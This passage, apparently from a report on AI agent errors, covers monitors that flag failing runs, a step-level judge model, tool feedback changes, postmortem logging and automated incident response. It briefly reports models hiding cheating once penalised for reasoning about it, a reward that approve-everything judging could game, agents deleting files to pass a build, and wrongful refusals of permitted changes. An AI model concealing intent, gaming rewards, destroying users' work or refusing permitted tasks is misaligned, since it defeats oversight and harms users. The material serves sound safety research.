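Undo and backups work best when somebody notices the error early. A test by Zhao and colleagues shows how well a model could warn of errors during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 2,659 partial transcripts, cut from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, and judged whether each run had already passed lock-in, the point of no recovery.

The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught few of the runs that had passed lock-in: 18.2% when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The median warning time was zero, so a typical alarm came no earlier than lock-in.

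Knowing the requirements helped much more with some errors than with others:

| Cause of the failure | Caught with the task's name only | Caught with the requirements too |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Limited capability | 12% | 30% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

An obstacle usually shows up in the transcript as error messages, but a monitor can't detect a dropped instruction without access to that instruction. Permission checkers had the same problem with limits they weren't given. Even when it was given the requirements, the monitor missed about two-thirds of the false premises. Its alarms would also be less reliable in everyday use if fewer than half of the runs were failing, because a larger share of them would come from healthy runs.

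A late alarm is still useful if the changes are reversible. In a filesystem like YoloFS, the user could abort the session even after lock-in and lose only the agent's work.

### Training a model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in transcripts. They used 1,904 transcripts with each step labelled correct or incorrect. They first trained Scout to imitate Gemini 3 Flash's explanations of these labels, then trained it on its own attempts, rewarding it for matching the labels.

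The reward had to discourage a lazy strategy. Most steps are correct, so a judge that approves everything is usually right. Let *R*c be the share of correct steps that Scout recognises, and *R*i the share of incorrect steps. Approving everything gives *R*c = 1 and *R*i = 0, which would still earn 0.5 if the reward were the average of the two. For failed runs, Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead:

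reward = 0.7 × *R*c × *R*i + 0.3 × *v*

Here *v* is 1 if Scout correctly decides that the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. Approving everything now earns nothing. A judge that recognises 90% of the correct steps and half of the incorrect ones earns 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3, or about 0.62. The second term matters early in training, when Scout may not yet find any incorrect steps, which makes the product zero.

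The researchers then had Scout choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, made the choice, the rate was only 84.3%. Scout's gains were smaller on SWE-bench (75.6% to 78.0%) and BixBench (50.1% to 53.2%), which covers a field absent from Scout's training data.

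Choosing among finished attempts is safe on a benchmark, where each attempt has its own copy of the environment. On a live server, each of five cleanup attempts could do damage, so each would need a separate copy or a filesystem that holds changes back. Scout may also select a destructive attempt, because its training labels can mark a harmful step as correct if it helps solve the task.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also interrupt an agent during a run. The results for choosing among finished attempts don't show how well that would work, because the model would have to judge each step without seeing its outcome.

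### Tools that report more

*Aegis* instead changes what the tools return. Its version of `cd` confirms the new folder and lists its contents. In the website run, GPT-5 assumed `cd` had worked because it printed nothing, and this reply would have shown that the agent was still in `/app`. Another tool, which returns only some of a patient's medical records, also gives the total number of records.

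These and other changes raised success rates by an average of 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the type of task, with the same models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3). The average gain was 11.8% on tasks whose failures the researchers had studied and 7.0% on new ones, so part of the benefit was specific to errors they already knew about.

On 30 of the studied tasks, which used a simulated filesystem, losing track of the current folder caused three GPT-4.1 failures before the changes and one after. Failures to follow the user's instructions only fell from seven to six, because better feedback about the disk gives an agent no information about what the user wants. Fixing one problem sometimes exposed another. Agents that learned how many medical records they were missing fetched more, then reached their text limit in four tasks.

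The models are old, and newer ones may lose track less often. But a clear message from `cd` would add almost no overhead, and it would help people too.

### Postmortems when the operator does not remember

A blameless postmortem relies on the engineer's memory. The organisation promises not to punish anyone, and in return the engineer explains honestly what they saw and believed. After an agent's error, it may be impossible to get such an account, because a new session normally starts with no memory of the old one. An agent still in the old session can reread its context, but it generates a new explanation from that text, and a leading question can influence the answer. Investigators therefore have to rely on what the harness and the tools recorded at the time.

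People still need the promise that they won't be punished for admitting mistakes, because someone created the token, turned off the approval prompts or never tested the backup. A similar argument applies to models. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. A developer who trains a model not to write down bad intentions may therefore lose the best evidence for the next investigation, much as an employer does by punishing engineers who speak up.

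Ezell and colleagues list the records that developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep. The table matches some of these records to the questions that arise when classifying an error, but Ezell and colleagues did not propose these matches.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent intend? | Its written reasoning before the command |
| Was the instruction still in view? | The complete input to the model at that step |
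| Did an error message reach the agent? | Separate logs of what the tool returned and what the harness passed on |
| What did the command change? | The state of the tool before, during and after its use |
| How did the agent get access? | The source of each password or token |
| Did a recent update cause the error? | Change logs for the model and the harness |
| Would it happen again? | The exact model version and settings, and access to that version |

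Full logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include only redacted or non-sensitive parts and that investigators be able to request the rest. Developers would keep full logs for a limited period, or longer if an investigation began. They could set a longer period from the start for agents doing riskier work, such as handling money. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

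YoloFS's journal records what each command did to the files, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. It also records refused accesses and the user's decisions. Aborting a session erases the journal along with the changes, so a user who wants to study a failure needs to copy the journal first.

### Responding to an incident automatically

In computer security, incident response means detecting a problem, containing it, restoring the system and preventing a repeat. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applied these stages to agents. A person writes rules in ordinary language, and each rule names the tool that triggers it, describes an incident to check for and lists what to do about it. For example, a rule might tell the agent to check, after running Python code, whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, looks for others and ends its original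 task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans.

In tests with GPT-5, agents detected more than 90% of incidents. They also completed the remedy and prevented a repeat in more than 95% of the cases where this was possible. The researchers wrote the rules from the test's descriptions of the risks, so these figures are for foreseen incidents. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, agents detected 84.6% of incidents in coding tasks.

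In the category for deleting sensitive files, the agent deleted the files in eight of 30 tasks. Xiao and colleagues report that it detected all eight deletions and wrote rules that prevented a repeat, but it could not restore the files. Some of the rules that GPT-5 wrote included the step "restore deleted file", which was impossible without a copy, such as one from a snapshot.

Written remedies made a clear difference where recovery was possible. Without them, the agent had to work out its own response, and its success rate fell from 92% to 81% in simulated household tasks and from 98% to 77% in a web browser. GitLab's engineers faced a similar problem when they had to repair a database without a proper written procedure. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

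The new rules apply to the agent's plan, so they may catch an agent that again plans to copy a password file. They would usually miss an execution slip, because the plan is sound and only the command is wrong.

### How a lesson reaches the next run

An engineer who has deleted a production database is unlikely to forget it, but an agent may start its next session just as likely to repeat the error. Somebody therefore has to build the lesson into the agent's instructions, its tools or the model itself.

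Instructions are the quickest to change. After the loss of `billing.log`, the user could add a line to the project's rules file saying that the database needs it. This would protect that file but not the next one with a misleading name. The agent could also lose or ignore the line. If every incident adds another rule, the rules file will come to resemble the overgrown rule books that Reason blamed for violations, and this could happen faster if the rules are written automatically.

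A change to a tool works even if the agent has forgotten the incident. For example, a clean-up command could accept only files that the build system had created. *Aegis* put an airline's rules for changing tickets into the booking tool, which then rejected forbidden changes. But GPT-4.1 failed three of 30 airline tasks because of these rules both before and after the researchers' changes. This count includes any task where the agent wrongly refused a permitted change, which the tool cannot correct because it never receives the request.

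*Aegis* recommends improving the tools before retraining the model, because tools are easier to change and inspect. Developers can also do both. Better tools raised the success rate of xLAM-2 8B, a model already trained for this sort of work, by 8.8% on new tasks.

Training could teach a broader habit, such as finding out which programs use a file before deleting it. But only people who can retrain the model can do this, and the result depends on what they reward. An agent that deletes an experiment to make room for a build passes the build's test, so a reward based on the final result would encourage it to do so again. Rahman and colleagues propose judging each step instead, but that would help here only if the judge treated the deletion as an error, which a judge trained on Scout's labels might not do.
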